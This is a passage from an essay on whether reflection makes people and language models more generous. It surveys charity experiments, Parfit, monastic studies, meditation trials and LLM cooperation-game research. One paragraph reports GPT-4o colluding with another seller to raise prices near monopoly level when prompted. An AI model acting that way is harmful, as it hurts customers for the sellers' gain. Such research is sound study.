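2. Most people would pay $25,000 or more, if they could afford it, to save their own child's sight.
3. The suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child.
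4. So it is good to give to an agency that prevents blindness from trachoma.

People who read this argument gave $3.98 on average, 54% more than the $2.58 given by those who read about physics. The other four finalists did almost as well, and the differences among the five could have been due to chance. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, a paper by Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie and two colleagues, reports that the five arguments raised donations by about $1 on average in a sample of 2,161 people.

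The argument is like a single step on Singer's escalator, from one's own child to somebody else's. It requires so little impartiality that a parent who cares 900 times as much about her own daughter as about a stranger's can accept every premise. It also works better for a first donation than for a hundredth, because someone who would pay $25,000 once for her child has not agreed to pay $25 for each of the thousands of children at risk.

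The same paper reports a second experiment, in which 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments from the contest. Schwitzgebel's *What types of argument convince people* (2024) gives the early results. Arguments that mentioned children, or a large benefit to the poor from a small sum, did comparatively well. Arguments that appealed to the reader's own interest did worse than those that didn't ($3.22 compared with $3.49), which counts somewhat against the view that people give mainly for their own benefit. Arguments that answered objections also did slightly worse than those that didn't, though we would expect such answers to help if readers were weighing the reasons carefully. These comparisons are rough because the researchers didn't design the arguments to differ in one feature at a time.

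Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found further signs that people do little calculation when an argument persuades them. In the first of three preregistered experiments, an argument like Singer's raised donations compared with a control, but a story told by someone who had received help raised them more. Facts and figures from an evaluation of a cash transfer programme also raised donations. The researchers then showed some people figures for a very effective programme and others figures for one with barely any benefit. Both groups donated roughly the same amount, so they apparently responded to the presence of numbers and ignored their size.

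Philosophical arguments can lead people to give away slightly more of a bonus they might not receive. Nobody in the contest argued for keeping the money, so the results don't show whether people respond to good reasons or to any confident text an experimenter gives them. The results also don't show whether the readers gave anything a month later.

### How much people give and how impartially

Suppose that Maria gives $3 when she sees a photograph of one hungry girl and $1 when she reads that millions of people are hungry. Thinking about this might lead her to give the same amount in both cases. That would make her more consistent, but it would make her less generous if the amount were $1 and more generous if it were $3. An experiment would have to measure both her total donations and the gap between them to detect both changes.

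In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found something like the first outcome. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, participants in their four studies received $5 for completing a short survey about technology and could then donate to Save the Children. People usually give more to a single victim they can identify than to victims who appear only as statistics. When the researchers taught participants about this discrepancy, or put them in an analytical frame of mind, participants gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell. The researchers concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", as quoted by the British Psychological Society.

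This supports the self-interest hypothesis up to a point, because reflection weakened a generous impulse and left people with more money. But participants learned only that their sympathy was inconsistent, not why the larger number of victims might deserve more, and lowering the bigger gift is the cheapest way to be consistent. In Schwitzgebel's test of 90 arguments, the most successful one also included the point that people evolved to care more about those nearby, but added that distant children matter just as much and that $5 could save a life. Its readers gave $4.88 on average, compared with $3.40 for the rest, though only about 100 people read it, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, learning about a bias need not make people callous if they also learn why the neglected victims matter.

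Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used a different exercise, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone behind a veil of ignorance chooses what should happen without knowing which of the people affected she will turn out to be. Take the footbridge dilemma, with one person on the bridge and five on the track below. If she is equally likely to be any of the six, her chance of survival is

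$$P(\text{survive} \mid \text{push}) = \tfrac{5}{6}, \qquad P(\text{survive} \mid \text{don't push}) = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Even a completely selfish person would want the push to happen. She then has to decide what is right when she does know who is who, and may feel she should give the same answer.

Participants who had first reasoned in this way made more choices that favoured the greater good, both in the footbridge dilemma and in dilemmas about medicine and self-driving cars. The footbridge result is weak evidence of benevolence, since Kahane and colleagues found that willingness to harm one person to benefit several has little to do with impartial concern. In a further test with real money, these participants more often chose a more effective charity over a less effective one. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, including that any exercise in taking another person's perspective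 would have had the same effect.

But choosing the better charity cost these participants nothing extra. They were deciding who should benefit, whereas the people in the study by Small and colleagues were also deciding how much to keep. The veil may be much less effective at getting people to give more. Eight of the 90 arguments in Schwitzgebel's test used a veil of ignorance or a similar thought experiment, and they had no detectable advantage over the others.

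Veil-of-ignorance reasoning can overcome people's bias in their own favour. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic which patients should get a ventilator if a hospital did not have enough. Older participants usually opposed favouring the young, but supported it after considering which policy they would want if they did not know their own age. The result held in samples of 414 and 1,276 people. If reasoning only defended first intuitions, these participants should have found reasons to save people their own age. However, they were answering a survey, and an older person who was short of breath might have answered differently.

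## Whether thinking about the self makes people less selfish

Behind a veil of ignorance, people set aside who they are while they answer a question. Derek Parfit thought that who they are matters less than they suppose, even when they know it. If he was right, that weakens Anna's last defence of putting herself first, which was that the stranger's toothache, though just as painful as her own, is not *hers*.

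### Parfit on personal identity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit claims that most people believe their continued existence is a deep fact, separate from facts about their bodies and minds. On that view, someone who is alive next year either is you or isn't, whatever else is true of them. Parfit instead defends the Reductionist View, that survival consists only of physical continuity, such as keeping the same brain, and psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits.

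One of Parfit's examples is a machine for travelling to Mars. It scans your body on Earth, destroys it and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner and carries on with your plans. Parfit argued that whether you would wake up on Mars or die and leave a double behind is an empty question, because someone who knows what happened to the body and the memories already knows everything there is to know. He thought it would be irrational to pay much more to go by spaceship.

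His earlier article *Personal Identity* (1971) uses a case in which one person divides into two:

1. People have survived the destruction of half their brain. So you could presumably survive if surgeons moved one half of your brain into a new body and destroyed the other half.
2. Suppose they move both halves instead, each into its own body. Two people wake up, both with your character and memories.
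3. They go on to live separate lives, so they are different people and you can't be both. They are also exactly alike at first, so nothing could make you one of them rather than the other.
4. If you are neither, you have not survived, although either half of the operation would have saved you by itself. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.
5. So your relation to each of these people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even if neither of them is you.

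Parfit thought that what matters is the psychological relation between you now and you in the future, and that part of this relation comes in degrees. You share far more memories and aims with yourself tomorrow than with yourself in forty years, so he thought it could be rational to care less about your distant future. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, but that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. He said he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others.

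### Caring less about oneself without caring more about others

Parfit called this only a report of psychological effects, and said that other people might be affected differently. His arguments don't require the two changes to go together. He found two positions equally defensible: the Extreme Claim, that if there is no deep fact about identity, people have no reason to be specially concerned about their own futures, and the view that psychological continuity is reason enough for special concern. He knew of no argument that refuted either. *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* uses similar cases to argue for a stronger conclusion, that nobody can rationally give special weight to their own interests. *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams, 1989) instead disputes the practical conclusions that Parfit drew from his view of identity.

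Even if Anna accepted the Extreme Claim, she could stop caring about her old age without starting to care about strangers, and spend her pension on holidays. Still, losing some concern for her future could make her more generous in certain cases. Suppose she makes a sacrifice only if

$$s \times b > f \times c$$

where *b* is the benefit to a stranger, *c* is the cost to her future self, and *s* and *f* are the weights she gives to the stranger's good and her own future good. If *f* is twenty times *s*, she will give up a future day of comfort only to spare a stranger more than twenty days of equal discomfort. If reflection halves *f* and leaves *s* alone, more than ten days will be enough. But if she has to pay today, nothing changes, because her present self is as close to her as ever. Parfit's view should therefore do most for generosity when the sacrifice lies in the future.

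He expected the effect to be modest in any case. He could briefly suppress his concern for his own future by thinking hard about the arguments, but it would soon return, because natural selection would have favoured animals that had it. He compared his lingering doubts to the fear people feel at the top of a skyscraper when they know they are safe.

### A test in Tibetan monasteries

Buddhist philosophers had long denied that any self persists through a person's life, and many of them drew a moral conclusion from this. Śāntideva, an Indian monk of the eighth century, asked why people protect themselves from future suffering but do not protect others from theirs. If the reason is that other people's pain doesn't hurt me now, the pain of the person I will become doesn't hurt me now either. Śāntideva also rejected the reply that everyone should deal with their own pain, because the hand protects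 the foot without feeling what the foot feels. He concluded that suffering has no owner, and that we should prevent all of it because it is suffering. Someone could instead conclude that nobody's suffering matters. Śāntideva replied that nobody disputes that suffering should be prevented. Most people don't dispute this about their own suffering, but Anna does dispute it about the stranger's.

Tibetan monks and nuns study this doctrine intensively, so they are good subjects for testing whether believing it makes people less selfish. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared monastics living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. Earlier research had found that beliefs about the persistence of the self affect charitable giving, and the team predicted that the monastics would fear death less and be more generous than the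 other groups.

The monastics did profess the doctrine. Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The average was 78.7 for Americans, between 49 and 57 for Hindus, Bhutanese and lay Tibetans, and 6.1 for monastics. All 60 monastics who answered gave a rating of 0 for how similar they would be in five years.

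To measure generosity, the researchers asked people to imagine that they had six months to live. A single dose of medicine would give them another six months, but if they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. Participants made this choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. Someone who weighed everyone's good equally would keep the medicine if the stranger would gain less than six months, and give it away if the stranger would gain more.

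| | Cope with death by thinking that no self persists | Fear of losing the self (1 to 7) | Would keep the medicine in all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 45% | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 75% | 3.63 | – |
| Indian Hindus | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |

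Both predictions failed badly. Most monastics would not give up six months of life even if a stranger would gain more than ten times as much. They were being asked to give up part of their own future, where a weaker sense of self should have helped most. They also feared losing the self far more than the other groups did, although they believe the self does not exist and were not more afraid of death in every respect. When the researchers asked thirty Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, the scholars averaged only 2.23 on fear of losing the self.

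Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics believed the doctrine of no-self but still felt like lasting selves, because remembering one's past and imagining one's future produces that feeling in everybody. They cite the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones and clearly treats the grief as his own. Buddhist philosophers similarly distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at the self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. Parfit also thought that the feeling could survive the argument, and compared it to the fear of looking down from a skyscraper window while knowing one is safe.

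This explains why the doctrine might fail to help, but not why monastics did worse than people who had never studied it. The researchers suggest that Christians and Hindus expect an immortal soul to survive death, whereas monastics have given up that hope but still feel that they are one person throughout this life. The monastics believed in life after death as firmly as the other groups, but they may not have expected to be the person who was reborn. This suggestion is ingenious, but it doesn't fit well with the results for nonreligious Americans, who feared losing the self much less. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study, describes Tibetan practitioners who fear death because they understand it closely, and who use that fear to fight desire and attachment. This might explain some of the fear scores, but it doesn't explain the monastics' answers about the medicine.

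The medicine answers have more charitable explanations. A monk may think that his life will do more good than a randomly chosen stranger's, or monastics may be more honest than other people about what they would do. The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody gave anything up. The researchers didn't ask lay Buddhists about the medicine, which makes the effect of monastic training hard to separate from that of Tibetan culture. Nor did they measure how selfish the monastics were before they entered the monastery, and people with an unusual fear of death may be more likely to enter one. The results are strong evidence that sincerely professing the no-self view is not enough to make people generous, but weak evidence that it makes them selfish.

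### Coins and mirrors

People can also pay attention to themselves without a theory of what a self is. Daniel Batson, who ran the experiments with Elaine and the electric shocks, studied this by letting people divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task offered a chance to win prizes and the other was dull. The experimenters provided a coin to flip for anyone who wanted to decide fairly.

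Of the participants who tossed the coin, between 85% and 90% ended up with the better task, although a fair toss would have given it to about half. In one experiment, people who took the better task after a toss rated the morality of how they had decided at 5.56 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.89 for people who took it without tossing. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, which means wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifice that being moral requires.

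Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways people could appear moral even to themselves. They might misperceive what they had done, or avoid comparing it with their moral standards. The researchers sat some participants in front of a mirror, which should make the comparison harder to avoid. Among those who faced the mirror and tossed a coin to decide who got the better task, only half assigned it to themselves, as chance would predict. Few people tossed the coin in either condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

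The experiment drew on a theory that the psychologists Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund had published in 1972. They proposed that when people's attention turns to themselves, they compare their conduct with their own standards. If they fall short, the comparison is unpleasant, and they either change what they are doing or try to think about something else. A mirror supplies no argument for fairness, so it can only strengthen a standard they already hold. The starting-values hypothesis is the same claim about reflection in general. Anna believes she ought to look after herself, so on this theory a mirror might stop her from giving to a beggar on impulse. Batson's results don't show whether that would happen, because his participants seem to have agreed that tossing a coin was fair.

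It is less clear that hypocrites fool themselves. Across four studies with 320 participants, *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports that people would let a coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing. If so, the mirror may have worked by making people feel watched rather than by exposing something they had hidden from themselves. The same studies found more moral integrity among participants with universalist values, which centre on the welfare of all people. Sie (2015) is kinder to Batson's participants, arguing that people may deceive themselves precisely because they care about morality. Batson became pessimistic about easy remedies. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he reports that even imagining oneself in the other person's place, as the Golden Rule recommends, had limited effects.

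### Meditation

A mirror holds a person's attention for a few minutes, while a course of meditation typically lasts several weeks. In mindfulness meditation, people observe their thoughts and feelings without judging them, which is a form of self-examination. In loving-kindness and compassion meditation, they deliberately call up warm feelings towards themselves, people they love and strangers. If people become kinder after rehearsing kindness for eight weeks, that suggests the training works, but we learn little about whether self-examination alone would have had the same effect.

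Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomised trials on 1,685 healthy adults and could combine the results of 16. Meditation had a moderate overall effect on social feelings and behaviour (a correlation of 0.26, equivalent to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups). It increased compassion and empathy but had no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or people's sense of connection with others.

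Two features of the trials made the reviewers suspicious of the results on compassion. Many trials compared meditators with people on a waiting list, who did nothing new and had no reason to expect a change. In others, the comparison group also had an activity, such as watching a nature video or taking a course in time management. And in about half of the trials, the person who taught the meditation was also an author of the paper. The reviewers concluded that compassion increased only when the comparison group was a waiting list, and only when an author was the teacher:

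| Trials measuring compassion | Average effect (correlation) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group had another activity | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Comparison group was on a waiting list | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.79 |
| Teacher was not an author | 0.26 | −0.07 to 0.59 |
| Teacher was an author | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.57 |

These figures support a weaker conclusion. The average effect was almost the same with either kind of comparison group, but the trials with an active group were too few or too varied to rule out zero effect. The gap between the two kinds of teacher is larger, but it could also be due to chance. The quality of the trials is a better reason for caution, since the reviewers graded 61% of them as weak and none as strong. In one paper, the researchers counted a result with a *p*-value of 0.069 as support for meditation, then on the next page called another result with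 the same value non-significant, when that suited their hypothesis.

A more important problem here is that the main measure in most of the compassion trials was a scale of *self*-compassion, which measures how kindly people treat themselves. A selfish person could therefore get a perfect score.

Later meta-analyses focused more on behavior. *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* combined 29 results from 3,100 participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Mindfulness made people less prejudiced and vengeful and more likely to help someone who was suffering, but it did not reliably increase generous helping. *Others in mind* (2023) also reports that mindfulness training makes people more prosocial, but the effect might be short-lived, and researchers would need longer follow-ups to find out.

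The most recent meta-analysis, from 2024, is the most relevant to generosity, but it covers brief loving-kindness meditation rather than mindfulness. Across ten studies with 683 participants, it found a small to medium effect on helpful behaviour, even against active comparison groups. In its three new experiments, participants who practised loving-kindness meditation felt more love than those who focused on their breathing, but did not consistently donate more.

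Longer training may do more. *Spreading positive change*, a review of the field, reports that Böckler and colleagues found more altruistically motivated behaviour after compassion-based training in a programme that lasted up to nine months. Sun (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, compared eight weeks of compassion training with an equally intensive relaxation programme in 876 Chinese secondary school pupils. A year later, scores for prosocial moral development had risen 0.28 standard deviations more in the compassion group. The relaxation programme is a better comparison than a waiting list, but higher scores don't show that the pupils gave anything up for others. Dolan (2026), in *Loving-kindness meditation fails to beat muscle relaxation for pain or social well-being*, reports that in a four-week online trial, loving-kindness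 meditation increased adults' social support no more than muscle relaxation did.

Mindfulness has sometimes made people less generous. *Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* reports that trained participants less often chose outcomes that benefited other people, contrary to the expectation that training would strengthen concern for others. *How to create a mindful community of practice* mentions research suggesting that a mindful state can reduce guilt and the motivation to make amends. That makes sense if the mirror worked by making people judge themselves, because mindfulness teaches them not to. Some traditional practitioners have also criticized mindfulness without ethics, and Kreplin and colleagues repeat their example of a sniper who is fully aware of his body, feelings and intentions as he pulls the trigger.

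The effect of mindfulness also seems to depend on what people are like beforehand. Berry (2020) describes experiments by Chen and Jordan in which mindfulness training increased donations to charity among participants who were already empathetic, whether or not the course taught ethics. Dolan (2025), in *Mindfulness boosts generosity only for group-oriented individuals*, describes a study in which naturally more mindful people were more helpful only if they saw themselves as connected to others. This result is a correlation, so something else may have made the same people both mindful and helpful. But Chen and Jordan compared training with other activities, and their result is close to what the starting-values hypothesis predicts for kind people. Confirming the other half of the prediction would require evidence that the same training makes selfish people give less.

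## Reasoning language models in cooperation games

Chen and Jordan could not observe how much the people they trained in mindfulness would have given without the training. Researchers can come closer to making that comparison with a language model by asking it the same question hundreds of times and having it reason at length before only some of its answers. Li and Shirado did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o to test whether it followed the pattern that Rand, Greene and Nowak had reported in people.

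### GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps

The model played one round of a four-player public goods game, in which it could put all or none of its 100 points into a pot that doubled. The prompt included the rules and a statement that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. It did not include an instruction to try to win points.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. A round of reflection on its first answer cut contributions by 57.7%.

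In one trial with five steps, the model clarified its objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and ended by considering uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest", although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest.

These results look like good evidence for the self-interest hypothesis, but the prompt left open whether the players would meet again. A calculating egoist who might meet the same players again could have a reason to contribute, yet GPT-4o became less cooperative.

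### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials for each game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B can answer with or without extended thinking, so each was compared with itself.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
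|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

The reasoning version was less generous in all fifteen comparisons, though the drop from 3% to 0% could be due to chance. Claude's cooperation hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model's generosity in one game is a poor predictor of its generosity in another.

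Other games tested whether the models would give up points to punish another player. In one, the model saw one player take points from another and could spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker, with no obvious gain to itself. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%, which fits the idea that reasoning models act in their own interest. But DeepSeek-R1, which had never contributed to the public good, punished the taker in all 100 trials, whereas a purely selfish player would have kept the 6 points.

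The order of the options may also have exaggerated the results. Contributing was always Option A, and some models may favour whichever option comes first. This can't explain all the results, because the dictator game has no lettered options, and GPT-4o chose the first option in only 13% of trials in another punishment game.

### Ten rounds together

In a further experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four, with every possible mix of the two models. Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat. All-GPT-4o groups gained an average of 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000 (100 per player per round), while all-o1 groups gained 740.

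In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, 57.5% of players contributed at first, but the rate settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less as it saw others keep their points, while o1 contributed slightly more. At first o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking a share of what they put in, but this advantage shrank as they stopped contributing.

If o1 was trying to maximise its own points, it did badly. Groups made up only of o1 players gained about 185 points per player, while groups of only GPT-4o players gained about 983. A more far-sighted egoist would have tried to establish cooperation, so o1's behaviour looks at least as short-sighted as it is selfish.

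### Groups that could reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models more ways to sustain cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round:

1. Every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two institutions. Only one of them allowed its members to reward and punish each other.
2. Players chose how many tokens to contribute. The total in each institution grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members shared it equally.
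3. Members of the sanctioning institution received another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Spending one token on a reward gave another member one token, and spending one on a punishment took away three.

The prompts gave the players no goal. If all seven players joined the sanctioning institution, contributed everything and kept their sanctioning tokens, each would earn 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

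| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | Fixed |
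| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | Fixed |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | Declined to nothing |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which all contributed less than the other four. People in the 2006 experiment the game was based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

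The three rows for o3-mini, however, show the same model at three levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose with each increase in effort. The researchers could afford only one run at high effort, and contributions varied widely within it, so the last increase may be due to chance. Still, these results give no sign that more reasoning made this model less cooperative.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the reasons the players gave. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among players in the increasingly cooperative groups than among those in the defecting groups. The defectors mentioned free-riding and the equilibrium in which nobody contributes more often. For instance, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in an institution that couldn't punish it.

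Llama's reasons were not purely altruistic either. In one round it contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". If all seven players were in the same institution, those 20 tokens would have returned only about 4.6 to Llama (20 × 1.6 / 7). The decision could still have paid off if it led others to reward Llama, a possibility Llama also mentioned. But Llama seems to have been wrong that maximizing the project's earnings would maximize its own payoff, and a better reasoner might have noticed the mistake.

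### Newer models

Both experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including some 2026 models. The models played 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

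Affonso found little difference in cooperation between the same model with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with reasoning and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% with and 28.5% without. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than the non-reasoning V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), although Li and Shirado had found the reverse.

The developer mattered more. Anthropic's four largest models all cooperated about 70% of the time. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline did not extend to all of OpenAI's newer models. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. These differences probably come from training, but Affonso could not identify which part.

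These percentages are rough measures of generosity. They combine several quite different games, including one about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. The largest models played each game only once against each opponent, and all their opponents followed fixed scripts.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the games. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in almost every trial in Li and Shirado's experiment. In Affonso's, it cooperated only 12.8% of the time even in the first round. Affonso told models that they would play ten rounds, and gave the options neutral labels in random order. These two experiments don't show which difference mattered, but neither is enough on its own to support a conclusion about the model's character.

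The last round of each game is especially informative because its timing was known to the models and cooperating could no longer earn anything in return. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, as a calculating egoist would. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6% of the time in round nine and 56.9% in round ten. It usually cooperated with opponents who had just cooperated (92.8%) and rarely with those who hadn't (4.5%), so it was reciprocating rather than helping everyone impartially. But it kept giving to cooperative partners when it had nothing left to gain. Affonso points out that it may just not have applied the logic of the final round.

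### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Most of the largest drops in cooperation come from comparing two different models, such as GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, and that training may have changed how the model treats other players as well as how much it reasons. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. More reasoning greatly reduced cooperation in GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, barely changed it in three Claude and Gemini models, and may have increased it in o3-mini.

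Reasoning could also reduce cooperation by correcting a misunderstanding, as it may in people. GPT-4o may contribute from habit without working out the payoffs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that GPT-4o cooperated too much by the standards of economic theory and responded little when the payoffs changed. The dictator game is a useful check because there is almost nothing in it to misunderstand. In that game, o1 gave only 8 percentage points less than GPT-4o, but in the public goods game it gave 76 points less. This suggests that much of the larger gap arose because o1 worked out the payoffs, not because it was less generous. This explanation does not fit Qwen3-30B well, since that model went from giving half its points to giving a tenth.

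GPT-4o's cooperation could also harm other people. Lu and colleagues had it set prices in competition with another seller. When the prompt encouraged collusion, it raised prices almost to the monopoly level, which benefits both sellers but hurts their customers. The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of the model, training each further on a small set of chosen examples. One version learned to pursue its own interest and the other to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both set lower prices than the original model when the prompt encouraged collusion. Such a pair would be ideal for testing the starting-values hypothesis, since researchers would know the models' values before asking them to reflect.

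A model told it is "participating in a game" may also interpret this as an instruction to win as many points as it can. Bluffing at poker doesn't make a person dishonest, and a model that keeps its points may similarly be trying to do what the user wants. Li and Shirado note that developers often train and test reasoning models on tasks that resemble contests, such as exams and board games, which could encourage this interpretation. The model's reference to maximising self-interest is also consistent with it. Affonso planned to vary the goals stated in the prompts but did not do so on a large scale. Such an experiment would help to settle whether this explanation is right. Reasoning also makes models more honest in some moral dilemmas, which would be surprising if it generally made them selfish.

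What a model reasons about seems to matter as well as how much it reasons. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model played games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers asked them to maximise their long-term reward and varied how many past rounds they could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds, but 20.6% when it could see 80. A single defection led to retaliation, and both stayed visible for many rounds.

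Cooperation generally declined more slowly when the models did not write out their reasoning. But the researchers also used reasoning to restore cooperation, by fine-tuning a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the long-term future of a public goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which were not in the training examples. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may also have simply learned to cooperate. In either case, the researchers had asked the model to maximise its own long-term reward, and cooperating was a sensible way to do so.

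### Changing a model's generosity from inside

The reasons a model writes may reflect a disposition it already has instead of creating one. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested this by steering a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, which means altering its internal activity while it runs. They first had it respond to 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with instructions to be altruistic and sometimes with instructions not to be. At each layer of the network they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and subtracted the average for the non-altruistic answers from the average for the altruistic ones. The result, *x*, is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with altruism. They then added a multiple of it to the activations *a* at one layer while the model played:

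$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x$$

A positive *β* pushes the model towards altruism, and a negative one pushes it away.

In a dictator game with $100, the model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with *β* = 3. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared about once per answer and "utility" almost never with *β* = 3, while with *β* = −3 "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer and "kind" not at all. The steering contained no argument and added no thinking time, yet it changed whether the model gave generous or self-interested reasons. Self-interested language in o1's reasoning is likewise weak evidence that the reasoning produced the selfishness, since o1's training could have produced both the language and the selfishness.

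Steering away from altruism worked less well, and strong negative steering sometimes made the model more generous, so the model may not represent selfishness as simply the opposite of altruism. The model's choices also did not always match its words. Sun and Zhang made a similar vector for forgiveness and tested it in a game where another player had betrayed the model's trust. With strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence but entrusted less money to the other player.

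*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, in finer detail. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In a dictator game, the model gave 49.1% of its money when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. The researchers picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the two conditions.

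They then sorted some of these features by whether they were more active in tasks that call for quick associations or multi-step reasoning. Features related to self-interest appeared in both groups, but those related to fairness were mostly in the reasoning group. To find out which features affected giving, the researchers copied their values from the selfish condition into the generous one. Changing the reasoning features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, while changing the quick-association features reduced it by only 1.0.

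Most of the fairness features in Llama-3.1-8B were among those active in reasoning tasks, which is some evidence that deliberation in language models is not inherently selfish. This evidence is limited because the model is small and has no built-in reasoning, and a feature that is active in reasoning tasks need not make the model deliberate when it divides money. The experiment is better evidence that the model has a general tendency towards generosity. Steering based on the dictator game raised the share of its money that the model invested in a trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and it also increased contributions to a public good. It had almost no effect on the answers to three arithmetic puzzles.

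### Cooperating with someone who thinks as you do

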